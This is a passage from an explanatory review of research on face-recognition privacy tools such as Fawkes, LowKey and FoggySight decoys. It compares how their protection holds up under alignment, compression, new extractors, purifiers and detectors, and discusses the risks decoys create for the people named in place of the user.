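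In the main example, the usual test shrinks a photo from 256 pixels wide to 112. A real system first cuts out an aligned region about 199 pixels wide and shrinks that to 112, so the face is 1.28 times as large when it reaches the extractor. The extractor therefore receives samples from different points of the photo, and a pattern tuned to the points sampled in the usual test can lose its effect.

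The researchers measured this by adding the steps of a real system one at a time to a test of MI-FGSM, a standard gradient method that allows the same size of change everywhere in the photo. Cropping reduced its protection by 4.7 percentage points, and resampling reduced it by a further 26.6. In a separate test, they kept the scale and crop fixed and moved the sampling points by half an output pixel. This reduced MI-FGSM's protection by up to 55.5 points, compared with at most 3.5 for their own method, which makes smoother changes and concentrates them on the face.

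Much of MI-FGSM's pattern is fine noise, which survives only if the system samples it at the expected points. LowKey should be less vulnerable because it computes its changes through alignment and favours smoother patterns. This is an inference, because the published methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues re-measured were TIP-IM and two make-up tools, not LowKey.

### Compression and noise

Social media sites usually compress uploaded photos as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. The compression barely affected LowKey in its developers' tests. When they saved the altered photos as JPEGs, Azure's rank-1 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, and Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.8%.

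Shan and colleagues compressed Fawkes photos at quality settings from 5 to 95, where lower numbers mean more compression. Protection fell, but the classifier's accuracy on everyone else fell more. Blurring left the protection rate above 98% while lowering normal accuracy by up to 18%, and random noise had no effect on protection. The researchers assumed that the operator knew exactly which extractor the user had computed the changes on. If the operator's classifier used that same extractor, the changes had probably moved the embeddings far enough to keep protecting the user even after losing some of their effect.

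A later test, in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. The researchers applied light JPEG compression (quality 90) and random noise to photos altered by three tools, then compared them with the originals using two extractors. Fawkes and OPOM, the tool that gives each person a reusable mask, both lost protection. Compression did not affect AMT-GAN, which adds digital make-up, and noise affected it slightly. However, the test used 100 photos whose embeddings had moved especially far, which left more room for a decline.

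Whether compression matters seems to depend on how far past the matching threshold a perturbation has moved the photo's embedding. If the embedding is only just past it, weakening the perturbation slightly can allow a match again. Zhang and colleagues report that JPEG compression and face restoration, in which a network rebuilds a clean-looking face, can both erase pixel noise. Some newer tools therefore change coarser detail, which is more likely to survive.

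### How visible are the changes?

Protecting a photo usually lowers its image quality. LowKey left some very large photos fairly clean and others badly marked. Azure's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.5% with a milder version of LowKey that penalised visible changes more heavily.

FaceCloak, which makes a mask from one photo, shows the same trade-off. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* reports an average SSIM of 0.81 (1 would mean no change) for altered celebrity portraits in one test. That equals a DSSIM of 0.095, more than 13 times the usual Fawkes budget. In another test, milder masks with an SSIM of 0.95 still achieved a protection rate of nearly 70% on extractors other than the surrogate.

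Which tool alters photos least can depend on the measure used. On the same portraits, TIP-IM had a better SSIM score (0.92) than FaceCloak but a worse LPIPS score (0.18, compared with FaceCloak's 0.13). A developer can therefore truthfully report better image quality on one measure even when the tool does worse on another.

### Public extractors in 2025 and 2026

*Protego* reports the recent test closest to a real gallery search. Its 20 users were celebrities in a FaceScrub collection of 41,176 photos, and a fifth of each user's photos served as probes. For a person with K photos in the gallery, the researchers measured what share of the K closest results showed that person. This share averaged 71.7% with no protection and at most 1.1% when either the gallery photos or the probes, but not both, carried masks. On LFW, the set of news photos, it fell from 70.1% to at most 2.2%.

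The extractor in that test was a weak AdaFace network trained on a fairly small data set. The strongest extractor in the same study scored 97.4% on unaltered FaceScrub photos. The tool also used the study's other nine extractors as surrogates, five of which had the same training data as the target. Both choices probably made protection easier.

FaceCloak's developers used larger groups of users and six extractors, all convolutional networks. The table gives average protection rates for masks computed with ArcFace as the surrogate. A user counted as protected at top 5 only if none of their photos was among the five closest matches.

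| Mask | Ordinary people, top 1 | Ordinary people, top 5 | Celebrities, top 1 | Celebrities, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPOM | 74.2% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 47.0% |
| AdvCloak | 79.8% | 70.9% | 66.4% | 55.2% |
| FaceCloak | 85.4% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 75.3% |

Each data set had 500 users, and only the probes were masked, not the gallery. The figures for OPOM and AdvCloak come from their own papers, and FaceCloak was allowed larger changes in some areas, so the differences between the tools are less certain than they appear in the table. Even with the best mask, the search listed the right celebrity in the top five for about a quarter of the probes.

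Parlayıcı and colleagues found that realistic alignment matters more on newer extractors. They altered 1,000 photos and compared each with its own original, first with the usual whole-photo test and then with proper detection, alignment and cropping. They used four older extractors and three newer ones that had not been used to compute the changes. The last column shows results with proper alignment when the method also accounted for alignment in computing the changes.

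| Method and extractors | Whole photo resized | Face aligned and cropped | Aligned, with alignment built into the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, older extractors | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| MI-FGSM, newer extractors | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Researchers' own method, older extractors | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Researchers' own method, newer extractors | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

MI-FGSM gave almost no protection on the newer extractors once the test aligned the faces, but building alignment into the method recovered much of the lost protection. The usual whole-photo test therefore overstates how well some tools work, though this doesn't show that protection is impossible. The test can also understate a tool's protection, as it did for TIP-IM, which already took alignment into account and scored 17.8% in the whole-photo test but 42.9% in the realistic one.

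Many of these tests share a second error. Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four match thresholds, which researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021. The thresholds are supposed to accept 1% of pairs of different people, but on whole photos they accept between 2.3% and 5.4%. Thresholds this low make it harder for an altered photo to count as hidden, so this error partly offsets the first.

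### Commercial services since 2025

The newer commercial tests compare one photo with another. Wang and colleagues altered photos with OPOM, AMT-GAN and Fawkes at its middle setting, then compared them with the originals on Amazon's service and Face++. Both services score similarity on a 100-point scale, and the match thresholds were 80 for Amazon and 74 for Face++. Most of the altered photos still matched their originals. AMT-GAN did best at preventing matches and OPOM did worst.

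Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to updates that the companies have made since the tools came out, which is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the original tests used different photos and methods. Comparing an altered photo with its own original is also a hard test for a tool to pass, because different photos of the same person start out less similar, so a smaller shift can prevent a match. Wang and colleagues also tried four other tools on Face++, and all four failed, but the images were cropped from published papers and may have been compressed or resized for publication.

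Parlayıcı and colleagues tested altered photos on Face++ and Rekognition in 2026. MI-FGSM hid 72.0% of photos in the usual laboratory test but only 13.1% on Face++. With proper alignment, the laboratory test gave 13.0%. Laboratory protection rates of 100% and 72% fell to 18% and 8% on Rekognition. Building alignment into the two methods they tested raised protection on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points.

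*Flux-Guard* (2026) presents a tool that makes a user's photo resemble a different, chosen person. The developers tested it on Face++ and Aliyun, a Chinese cloud service, and reported high average similarity to that person. This result doesn't show that the tool hides anyone, because an altered photo can resemble the chosen person and still match the user. Wang and colleagues point out that a searcher could find the user by looking at the second name on the list of matches.

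LowKey's developers searched a commercial gallery in 2021 for people who had altered their reference photos, but none of these three studies did so. Limited access may be one reason, since *Protego* reports that Microsoft now requires manual approval to use Azure's face recognition. In an August 2026 survey of the field, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is still scarce, and that published results are hard to compare because studies use different extractors, data sets and image processing.

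### Are the tools still available?

Fawkes had no app when LowKey's developers criticised it in 2021. Its team later released versions for Windows and macOS, which Wang and colleagues described as available in September 2025. Wang and colleagues add that updates meant to improve transfer had only a weak effect on the commercial services. LowKey came out as a free web tool hosted by the University of Maryland, and it is unclear whether it is still running.

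## Can other people's photos hide someone whose clean photos are already collected?

If Alice's unaltered photos are already in a gallery, altering new ones does little to hide her, because one clean reference near the probe is enough for a match. But the system names her only if her closest reference is nearer to the probe than anyone else's photo, so other people can hide her by adding photos of themselves, altered so that their embeddings are nearer to the probe than hers. FoggySight (Evtimov et al., 2020) relies on volunteers to do this. Fawkes has a similar option in which the user runs a second account.

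### Crowding out the clean photos

In FoggySight, volunteers alter photos of themselves so that the embeddings are close to those of the person they want to protect, say Alice. They post these photos, called decoys, under their own names, and people who look at them still see the volunteers. An operator who scrapes the decoys stores vectors that are close to Alice's but labelled "Bob" or "Carla".

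For each photo x, the software looks for the pixel changes δ that

minimise ‖e(x + δ) − v‖² subject to no colour value changing by more than ε

where e(x + δ) is the scaled embedding of the altered photo and v is the target, a point near the protected person's embeddings. The limit ε is relative to the spread of the photo's colour values. If they have a standard deviation of 60 out of 255, an ε of 0.06 allows changes of about 4 levels.

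On the circle, Alice's clean references are at 10° and 20° and her probe is at 15°. Suppose Bob, Carla and Dana each post one decoy, and the decoys land at 16°, 13° and 18°. The closest photo is now Bob's, so the system returns "Bob". The three closest photos are all decoys, but the five closest include both of Alice's.

Evtimov and colleagues measured protection in three ways:

- Recall at k is the share of the k closest photos that show the person in the probe. In the example it is 0 for a list of three and 40% for a list of five.
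- The discovery rate at k is the share of probes for which at least one of the k closest photos shows that person. Alice's probe counts as a discovery at k = 5 but not at k = 3.
- Identity uniformity at k is 1 minus the number of different people among the k closest photos, divided by the number of people in the gallery. With four people in the gallery, it is 0.25 for the list of three and 0 for the list of five. Despite the name, a low value means that the list contains many different people.

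The discovery rate matters most if an investigator will check every candidate. Identity uniformity makes sense only for small galleries, because in a gallery of a million people, a list of 50 photos always scores at least 0.99995, no matter how many names it contains.

### Where should the decoys land?

Evtimov and colleagues compared four targets:

- One shared photo: every volunteer aims at the same reference. This is the simplest plan and reveals the least about Alice, which matters because it is possible to reconstruct a face from its embedding.
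- A random reference: each decoy aims at one of her clean photos, chosen at random.
- The mean: every decoy aims at the average of her reference embeddings.
- A fitted sample: each decoy aims at a random point from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as her references.

Volunteers can't know where Alice's next probe will land, but the mean of her photos is the best single guess. In the ArcFace measurements, training photos were on average 38° from the mean of their own person's photos. Two photos that are each 38° from the mean, in perpendicular directions, are about 52° apart. A decoy at the mean is therefore closer to a typical probe than a typical clean photo is, and it stays closer even if it misses the mean by almost 38° in a third perpendicular direction. A decoy aimed at the shared photo or a fitted sample has no such margin, because even a perfect hit is about as far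 from the probe as a clean photo.

If decoys landed exactly on random references, they would be evenly mixed with the clean photos. With r decoys per clean photo, the photo nearest to the probe would then be clean with probability 1/(r + 1), or 20% when r = 4.

### Results with a known extractor

Evtimov and colleagues used the same 19 people from VGGFace2 as in their test of people acting alone. They altered each person's 50 reference photos 18 times, once towards each of the other people, and built galleries from samples of these decoys and the clean photos. The volunteers used the operator's own extractor to compute their changes.

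| Target | Closest photo shows the right person | Right person among the 100 closest photos |
|---|---|---|
| One shared photo | 80–90% of probes, even with strong changes | Over 90% |
| Random reference | About 20%, for ε of 0.04 or more | 100% |
| Mean | 10–20% higher than for a random reference | Less often than for a random reference |
| Fitted sample | Same as the mean, or worse | Same as the mean, or worse |

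Random references gave the best protection when the search returned only a few photos. With the mean as the target, the closest photos still often belonged to the protected person. This is probably because real photos vary less neatly than in the geometric argument. The gallery may contain a photo with the same pose and lighting as the probe that is much closer to it than the mean is.

The mean did better on long lists, with a lower discovery rate at k = 100 and the fewest decoys needed to lower recall at k = 50. Evtimov and colleagues call it the most effective target and report that two to four decoys per clean photo are enough when the volunteers know the extractor. But in their results, random references work better against a system that returns a single name.

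No target kept people out of long lists completely. With 18 decoys per clean photo, an evenly mixed list of 100 would still contain about five clean photos. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because nearly all 19 people appeared in such lists when the references were random and ε was at least 0.06. Raising ε above 0.06 added little.

### Results with an unknown extractor

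Volunteers usually don't know which extractor the operator uses, so their decoys need to work on extractors they weren't made with. To help with this, the software randomly flipped, cropped and brightened each photo and added noise at every step of the search, which favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel positions. Evtimov and colleagues then made decoys with one network and tested them on another that had the same architecture but different training data. The closest photo showed the right person for about 90% of probes without decoys and for less than 40% with enough decoys.

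For Microsoft's Azure Face, they computed the decoys on both networks at once. With ε at 0.5 and 36 decoys per clean photo, the service identified the protected person in less than 10% of probes. If the decoys had mixed evenly with the clean photos, the figure would have been about 3%. They estimate that getting below 50% takes at least five decoys per clean photo, where even mixing would give 17%, so many decoys evidently land too far away to help.

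The Azure test covers only the top answer because the service returned at most one name. A wrong name or no name counted as protection. Azure also appears to use a trained classifier, so the result is weak evidence about nearest-neighbour search. An ε of 0.5 allows changes of about 30 levels in the photo described above, nearly four times the limit in OPOM. Evtimov and colleagues judged the loss of quality negligible from sample images but did not ask users.

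The number of decoys needed is a bigger obstacle. At the Azure ratio of 36 decoys per clean photo, someone with 50 scraped photos would need 1,800 decoys. If a community protects all its own members, each member has to post, on average, 36 decoys for every clean photo of themselves that the operator holds. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the scheme for creating doubt about who is in a photo, but warn that it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must avoid discovery.

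### Votes and averages

Evtimov and colleagues measured lists of matches, but an operator can process those lists in ways that favour Alice's clean photos. In the circle example, the five closest photos give Bob, Carla and Dana one vote each and Alice two, so a five-neighbour vote returns "Alice". Spreading the decoys over many volunteers makes Alice more likely to win the vote, because each volunteer's name then gets few votes.

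Averaged templates also weaken the decoys. If Bob has nine ordinary photos at 60° and one decoy at 16°, his template is at about 56°. Alice's probe and her own template are both at 15°, about 41° from Bob's template. Bob's decoys would matter only if most of his stored photos were decoys for Alice.

### A second account instead of volunteers

Shan and colleagues proposed a version that one person can carry out alone. The user opens another account with no visible link to the main one and fills it with photos of someone else, such as public pictures, a friend's photos or computer-generated faces. Fawkes alters each photo so that its embedding is close to the embedding of one of the user's real photos.

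The scheme targets trained classifiers. Alice's leaked clean photos and the second account's photos have similar embeddings but different names, so the classifier has to draw a boundary between them, and many of her later probes fall on the wrong side. In the test, the second account had one photo for each photo the user had altered, and the user and operator used the same extractor. The protection rate stayed above 87% while clean photos made up less than 31% of the operator's photos of the user. Without the second account, about half that share of clean photos undid most of the protection. Doubling the second account's photos raised protection by another 5.5%.

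When Shan and colleagues computed the photos for four extractors at once, average protection stayed above 65% over the same range. This shows that a user can prepare for several known extractors. The operator used one of those four, so the experiment didn't test whether the photos work on an unknown extractor.

Protection could be much lower in a nearest-neighbour search, which returns Alice's name whenever one leaked photo is closer to the probe than every photo in the second account. The user also doesn't know which photos have leaked, so the software can't target them directly.

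*Oriole* (2021), a paper on defeating Fawkes, describes another countermeasure, in which the operator applies Fawkes-style changes to the probe before identifying it. On the circle, this might move Alice's probe from 15° to 155°, away from the second account's photos and next to her own altered references at 150° and 160°. It works only if the gallery holds altered photos under her name and the operator can move the probe in roughly the same direction. If someone's own references are all clean and the only altered photos are other people's decoys, the operator has no altered references under that person's name to move the probe toward.

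### Who gets named instead?

When Alice alters her own reference photos, the system may find no match for her, whereas decoys work by producing a close match to somebody else. If only one volunteer protects her, searches for her return that volunteer's name, and the volunteer may face whatever consequences were meant for her. Evtimov and colleagues therefore propose that no volunteer should supply much more than an equal share of anyone's decoys. This helps if a person reads the whole list of matches and sees many names, but a system that acts only on the closest match still picks out one volunteer per search, with a high score.

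A second account that uses a friend's photos may get the friend into trouble, a risk avoided by using an invented face and name. *SoK* raises the possibility that a tool's user commits a crime and police arrest the person whose name the search returns, which would harm both that person and the victim. The survey adds that police often act hastily on partial matches. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately direct matches at a celebrity and fabricate evidence of a crime, and that the damage to the celebrity's reputation might outlast the correction.

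Someone also has to coordinate the volunteers. Evtimov and colleagues suggest using a browser extension or phone app, but volunteers may run old versions, choose the wrong targets or drop out. They may also target photos that are decoys for other people. In a test where every targeted photo was a decoy, protection did not suffer, but everyone in that test was both a volunteer and a protected person, so the errors balanced out. If only some people took part, some could end up with too few decoys.

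A social media company could assign the decoys centrally. *SoK* favours this because a platform can also alter photos that other people post of a person. Users would not have to trust one another, but they would depend on the platform, and clean photos on other sites would remain exposed. If the company altered everyone's photos by default, people who had never volunteered would also become decoys.

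### Photos from before 2020

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that an operator can avoid every decoy by matching new probes only against photos posted before the first poisoning tools came out. Fawkes appeared in July 2020. By then, Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photos, according to press reports that Shan and colleagues cite.

The objection is strongest for the people collaborative schemes are meant to help, who need help because clean photos of them are already online. It doesn't apply to someone who had no public photos before 2020. Restricting the gallery to old photos leaves out newcomers and works less well for people who were children or teenagers at the time, but the operator can also keep a newer collection and search the older one first. An operator who starts scraping now would need reliable upload dates and would miss photos that people have since deleted.

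Operators could also try to filter out decoys. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on clean and altered photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered, and it found 99.8% of the altered photos. They did not test FoggySight decoys, but the method needs only examples of a tool's output. Filtering would especially weaken Alice's protection here because her clean references would remain, whereas if she had altered all her own photos, a filter would leave the operator with no photos of her.

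### Later schemes

Few later tools use other people's photos to hide someone. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) defines protection through the gallery as altering only the protected person's own images, which excludes decoys from volunteers. Zhang and colleagues list two later methods that deal with many users at once. Collaborative FPP (2023) coordinates the changes on a server to reduce how much the group as a whole reveals, and Diversity Mask (2024) keeps users from all moving towards the same decoy identity. Both address problems that arise when many people alter photos against the same service, but not the clean photos an operator already holds.

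## Does the protection last when the operator changes the extractor?

Alice alters each photo once, before she posts it. An operator who scrapes the photo can keep it for years and run it through any extractor that comes out in the meantime. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that users therefore lose, because Alice's changes have to work on every extractor the operator may use, including ones trained to resist her tool. They add that tools such as Fawkes can leave people worse off, because someone who would otherwise have posted no photos may post altered ones and trust the changes to protect them.

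### Who moves last?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set out the argument as two games. In the one-round game, the user takes photos X with the correct names Y, alters them to get X′, and releases them. The operator builds a system f from X′ and Y, then receives an unaltered photo x of the user, whose name is y. The user wins if

X′ looks almost the same as X, and f(x) ≠ y

Most tests of Fawkes and LowKey have this form. A tool that defeats the operator's current extractor wins, and the game ends there.

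In the repeated game, the user releases new photos in every round, the operator keeps the photos from all earlier rounds, and both sides can change their methods. Suppose Alice uses one tool in 2021 and switches to a better one in 2023. In 2024 the operator gets an extractor that resists the old tool but not the new one. The operator can ignore everything Alice has posted since 2023 and match her against the 2021 photos. Her new tool doesn't protect those photos, because she can't change the copies the operator already holds.

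The researchers therefore reject the idea of an arms race, in which each side's improvements cancel the other's. A better tool protects only future photos, while a better extractor can expose all the past ones. The operator also gets many attempts. If each new extractor had an independent 10% chance of resisting a given tool, the chance that at least one of 20 would resist it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real extractors have a lot in common, so the true figure could be much lower, but it can only rise as more come out.

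The argument depends on faces changing slowly. If old photos stopped matching after two years, the operator would have to use newer ones. The researchers cite evidence that a system can match a person of 30 to photos taken at 20. Matching is less reliable when the stored photos show the person as a young teenager.

The operator also has more information than users do. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the operator can run them and study how they alter photos. Users can't run the operator's extractor and may never find out whether their changes worked.

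The order is reversed for someone who wears patterned glasses or unusual make-up in front of a camera. The operator has already chosen an extractor, and the wearer can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues leave such cases out of their games for this reason. But the wearer loses this advantage if the operator keeps the footage. *SoK* describes changes to the probe as one-time protection and notes that operators can add probes to the gallery. A masked selfie that someone downloads and uses as a probe has the same weakness, because they can repeat the search later with a newer extractor.

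### Waiting for a better extractor

The operator's simplest strategy is to ignore altered photos and upgrade the extractor from time to time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this the oblivious strategy, because the operator needn't know that the tools exist. They tested it with the FaceScrub set-up described earlier, which uses nearest-neighbour matching and a gallery of 530 people. They protected 20 users, one at a time, with each tool at its strongest setting.

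The researchers tried seven extractors and two versions of Fawkes. Version 0.3 came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021, when version 1.0 replaced it. Version 1.0 used a newer surrogate. The table shows where the altered photos made the system miss the user much more often.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes (its surrogate) | Yes | Yes |
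| FaceNet | No | Yes | Yes |
| VGG-Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes, 100% error (its surrogate) | Yes |
| ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace | No | No | Yes |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | No | No | No, 16% error |

Upgrading the tool didn't help people who had already used the old version. When a user altered half of their photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the error rate on the Celeb1M extractor was only 6%, compared with 100% for version 1.0 alone. Version 0.3 had barely changed the photos' embeddings on that extractor, so those photos worked like clean ones, and a nearest-neighbour search needs only one clean photo to identify someone.

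LowKey was harder to defeat. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, not to recognise faces, and in its original form it identified only 83% of ordinary probes. Its error rate for LowKey users was 29%, which is 12 percentage points more than for everyone else. Fine-tuning it on two collections of face photos raised its accuracy above 95%, but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers then took a weighted average of the two networks' weights:

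θ = 0.6 · θ(fine-tuned) + 0.4 · θ(original)

This version failed to identify about 8% of ordinary probes and missed LowKey users 16% of the time. LowKey still doubled the error rate, but it gave users little protection because the system identified them 84% of the time.

Waiting alone would not have produced this result. Ordinary fine-tuning produced an accurate extractor, but LowKey could still fool it. The researchers apparently chose the value 0.6 because it gave both accuracy and resistance to LowKey, and an operator who had never heard of LowKey couldn't have tested for that resistance.

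The dates also weaken the case for waiting. LowKey and CLIP both came out in January 2021. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes that failed against it. FaceNet and VGG-Face are older than either version of Fawkes. Most of the failures in the table therefore show that a tool didn't transfer to a different extractor, not that it stopped working over time. Both kinds of failure help the operator, but a user might be able to fix poor transfer by using more surrogates.

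The researchers tested the effect of time more directly on ImageNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects. They altered the photos to fool four networks from 2015 at once, changing each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255. On those four, the share of photos with the right label among the top five guesses fell from 93% to zero. They then gave the same photos to later networks, including these six:

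| Network | Year | Right label ranked first, unaltered and altered | Right label in top five, unaltered and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76%, 8% | 93%, 36% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2016 | 79%, 15% | 95%, 44% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80%, 25% | 95%, 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85%, 49% | 98%, 79% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | 2019 | 79%, 29% | 94%, 61% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83%, 57% | 97%, 86% |

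The trend is clear but uneven. The 2019 network did worse than the 2018 one, whose developers had pretrained it on a very large set of web images. The amount of training data may therefore matter as much as the year. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the old changes nearly ineffective against later networks, which fits the top-five figures better than the others. Even the 2020 network lost 26 points when only its first guess counted. This partial recovery would be more damaging in a face search, because one recovered photo can be enough for a match.

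### Training an extractor on the tool's own output

An operator who doesn't want to wait can use the tool to make training examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They took clean, labelled photos of 265 people in FaceScrub, none of whom would later play the part of the protected user.
2. They ran these people's photos through the tools. Fawkes 0.3 altered the photos of all 265, LowKey those of 150, and Fawkes 1.0 those of 50.
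3. They added a final layer to the WebFace extractor and trained the whole network to give the clean and altered photos of each person the same name.
4. They discarded the final layer and used the rest as an ordinary extractor.

Before this training, users of the three tools had error rates of 55–77%, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, the users' error rates were no higher than the average. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, gives an error rate of 5–8% for both protected and unprotected people. The new extractor also resisted all three tools on photos from PubFig, which was not used in its training. Similar training worked for both kinds of trained classifier the researchers tried.

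The training took only 500 steps of 32 photos each. It was easier than adversarial training, in which the developer keeps computing new changes to fool the latest version of the network. Here the changes are fixed, because the users have already posted their photos. The extractor only has to ignore the patterns that existing tools produce, and a new tool could still fool it.

Fawkes's developers had already put this WebFace extractor through adversarial training to make it a better surrogate. That helped a little, but the three tools could still fool the extractor before the extra training, so the earlier training can't explain the result on its own.

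Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that an operator might get a resistant extractor without trying. Some people have both clean and altered photos online, and a network that trains on both will learn to treat them alike. This probably has little effect now, since altered photos must be a tiny share of the faces on the web.

### Spotting the altered photos

The detector that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained to spot altered photos classified 99.8% of new photos correctly for both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes. Weaker Fawkes settings were only slightly harder to detect, with accuracy of 99.6% for the medium setting and 99.1% for the low one.

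The detector partly worked on photos altered by a tool it had not been trained on. After training on Fawkes photos, it classified 99.4% of LowKey and clean photos correctly. A detector trained on LowKey photos raised no false alarms but caught only 43.9% of Fawkes photos, for an overall accuracy of 71.9%. It missed the rest mostly because its cut-off was too high. It scored a random altered photo above a random clean one 98.3% of the time, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more.

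Mistakes do little harm when an operator uses the detector to filter a gallery, because a false alarm discards only one usable photo. The researchers also warn of a more worrying use, in which police single out people for trying to hide.

The detector would wrongly flag more clean photos in practice than in the test, where half the photos were altered. Suppose only one photo in a thousand is altered, and the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of clean photos. In a million photos, it would correctly flag about 1,000 and wrongly flag about 2,000. One flagged photo would then be poor evidence against anyone, although a person with 20 flagged photos would still stand out.

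### Using two extractors

A resistant extractor is less useful if it makes more mistakes on people who haven't altered their photos. The CLIP version, for example, was slightly less accurate than the best face extractors. Few people alter their photos, so an operator might not want to accept more errors across the whole gallery to identify those who do.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid this by keeping both extractors. The system first searches with MagFace, the more accurate one. If the best match's similarity score is below a cut-off, the system searches again with the resistant extractor. They set the cut-off so that fewer than 2% of ordinary probes needed the second search. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary photos, and it kept most of the other extractor's resistance.

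On the circle, suppose Alice's altered photos are at 150° and 160°, her probe is at 15°, and Dana isn't in the gallery. The closest photo is Bob's, with a cosine of 0.707. That is below the threshold of 0.8, so the system searches again with the resistant extractor, which places Alice's altered photos close to her probe, and returns "Alice". A close lookalike in the gallery can still protect Alice. If Dana is there, the first search returns Dana's name at 0.906, so the system doesn't run the second search.

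When a person reviews the results, the system can show the best match from each extractor, which also covers the case with Dana. MagFace's first choice was right for 96.6% of ordinary photos, and one of its first two was right for 96.8%. Taking one name from each extractor did much better than taking two from MagFace, because the two extractors make very different mistakes.

These tests don't measure false matches for strangers, because every probe showed somebody who was in the gallery. Most people who walk past a shop camera may not be in it. A stranger should get a low score in the first search, so nearly every stranger would go on to the second and have another chance of a false match. If each search alone raised a false alarm for 0.2% of strangers, the two together would do so for up to 0.4%. The operator could offset this with stricter thresholds, but would then miss more people who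 are in the gallery.

Users could try to prevent the second search by colluding, as described earlier, so that the first search returns a confident match. Suppose Alice and Bob each alter their photos to match the other's real face. A photo labelled "Bob" now lies at 16° on the circle, 1° from Alice's probe, and the system returns "Bob" with a cosine of 0.9998. Because the match is so close, the system doesn't run the second search with the resistant extractor.

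The operator can respond by running the detector on the matching photo. If the photo has been altered, the system ignores the match and uses the resistant extractor instead. Alice and Bob would then need changes that make their photos match each other's faces and also escape the detector. They would have to find these changes before the operator had chosen a detector, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the users would soon lose this exchange. They base this on reasoning and don't test it, or measure how well the detector works on photos designed to fool it.

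### Cleaning the photos first

Operators can also keep the extractor and purify the photos, which means processing them to remove the added pixel changes before the system computes embeddings. Wen (2024), in *PuFace*, trained a network to do this. It takes any photo, altered or not, and outputs a cleaned version, so the operator doesn't need a detector to find the altered ones.

If x is a clean photo, x′ its altered version and P the purifier, training reduces

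average pixel error between P(x′) and x, squared + average difference between h(P(x′)) and h(x)

where h is a helper extractor, in this case MagFace, that the operator needs only during training. The pixel term keeps the output looking like the original photo. The other term makes the purifier correct whatever moves the embedding, even if it is too faint to affect the pixel term much. Wen also multiplied the changes in the training photos by five, which made the purifier better at removing changes of normal size.

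The training set was 10,000 photos that Fawkes had altered. At the reported speed of 75 seconds for four photos, altering them all would take about 52 hours on one graphics card. Wen then tested the purifier on FaceScrub, again with 20 users protected one at a time. The next table gives protection rates for nearest-neighbour search. Its third column shows the range for four general-purpose purifiers, which other researchers had developed to counter small pixel changes of any kind.

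| Extractor and tool | No purifier | General-purpose purifiers | PuFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, Fawkes | 97.4% | 78.8–96.8% | 3.3% |
| VGGFace2, LowKey | 77.8% | 56.3–77.2% | 0.9% |
| ArcFace, Fawkes | 19.5% | 10.6–19.0% | 0.9% |
| ArcFace, LowKey | 91.2% | 74.1–93.1% | 21.7% |

The purifier was trained without any LowKey photos, but it removed most of LowKey's protection. Across all the tests, including those with trained classifiers, the average protection rate fell from 69.8% to 7.6%. In the nearest-neighbour tests, the system still identified more than 99% of other people's photos correctly.

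These conditions were hard for the purifier because the operator used the tools' own surrogates, on which the changes work best. Some protection survived where a tool had that advantage, as with LowKey on ArcFace. An operator who also changed the extractor would probably remove more of the protection.

The gap between PuFace and the general-purpose methods helps explain a result that seems to contradict it. *AEGIS* (2025) describes a tool that alters three-dimensional face avatars, and tests the altered avatars under 49 transformations, including compression, noise removal, face restoration and combinations of these. On average, only 0.44% of the altered avatars matched the right person afterwards, and the worst transformation raised this to 3.33%. A version with less visible changes gave weaker protection, with an average of 4.83% and a maximum of 15.0%.

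All of these were general methods, and none was a purifier trained on AEGIS's output. General methods also did badly against Fawkes and LowKey, until Wen trained a purifier specifically for them. The AEGIS result therefore shows that strong changes can survive routine processing, but not that they would survive an operator who studied the tool. It also comes from comparing pairs of faces, not from searching a gallery.

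Some newer tools create the altered face with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in steps. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* reports that these tools often have low protection rates because the noise removal also removes part of the protective change. It proposes a way to reduce this effect while the tool is making the image. An operator could presumably run a diffusion model over the finished photo to remove some of the protective change.

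### Do newer tools last longer?

Most tests of newer tools can't show whether protection will last against later extractors, because the extractors they use are older than the tools. AuraMask's two-extractor filters, from 2026, hid people about as well as LowKey did and better than Fawkes, but the one extractor that Lagogiannis and colleagues held back for testing was FaceNet, from 2015. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, also from 2026, covers more extractors, including ArcFace and CosFace, and tests its masks against noise, blur, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast, but not against an extractor or purifier trained on the masks. Good results on an unfamiliar old extractor are evidence that protection transfers between extractors, but little evidence that it will work against future ones.

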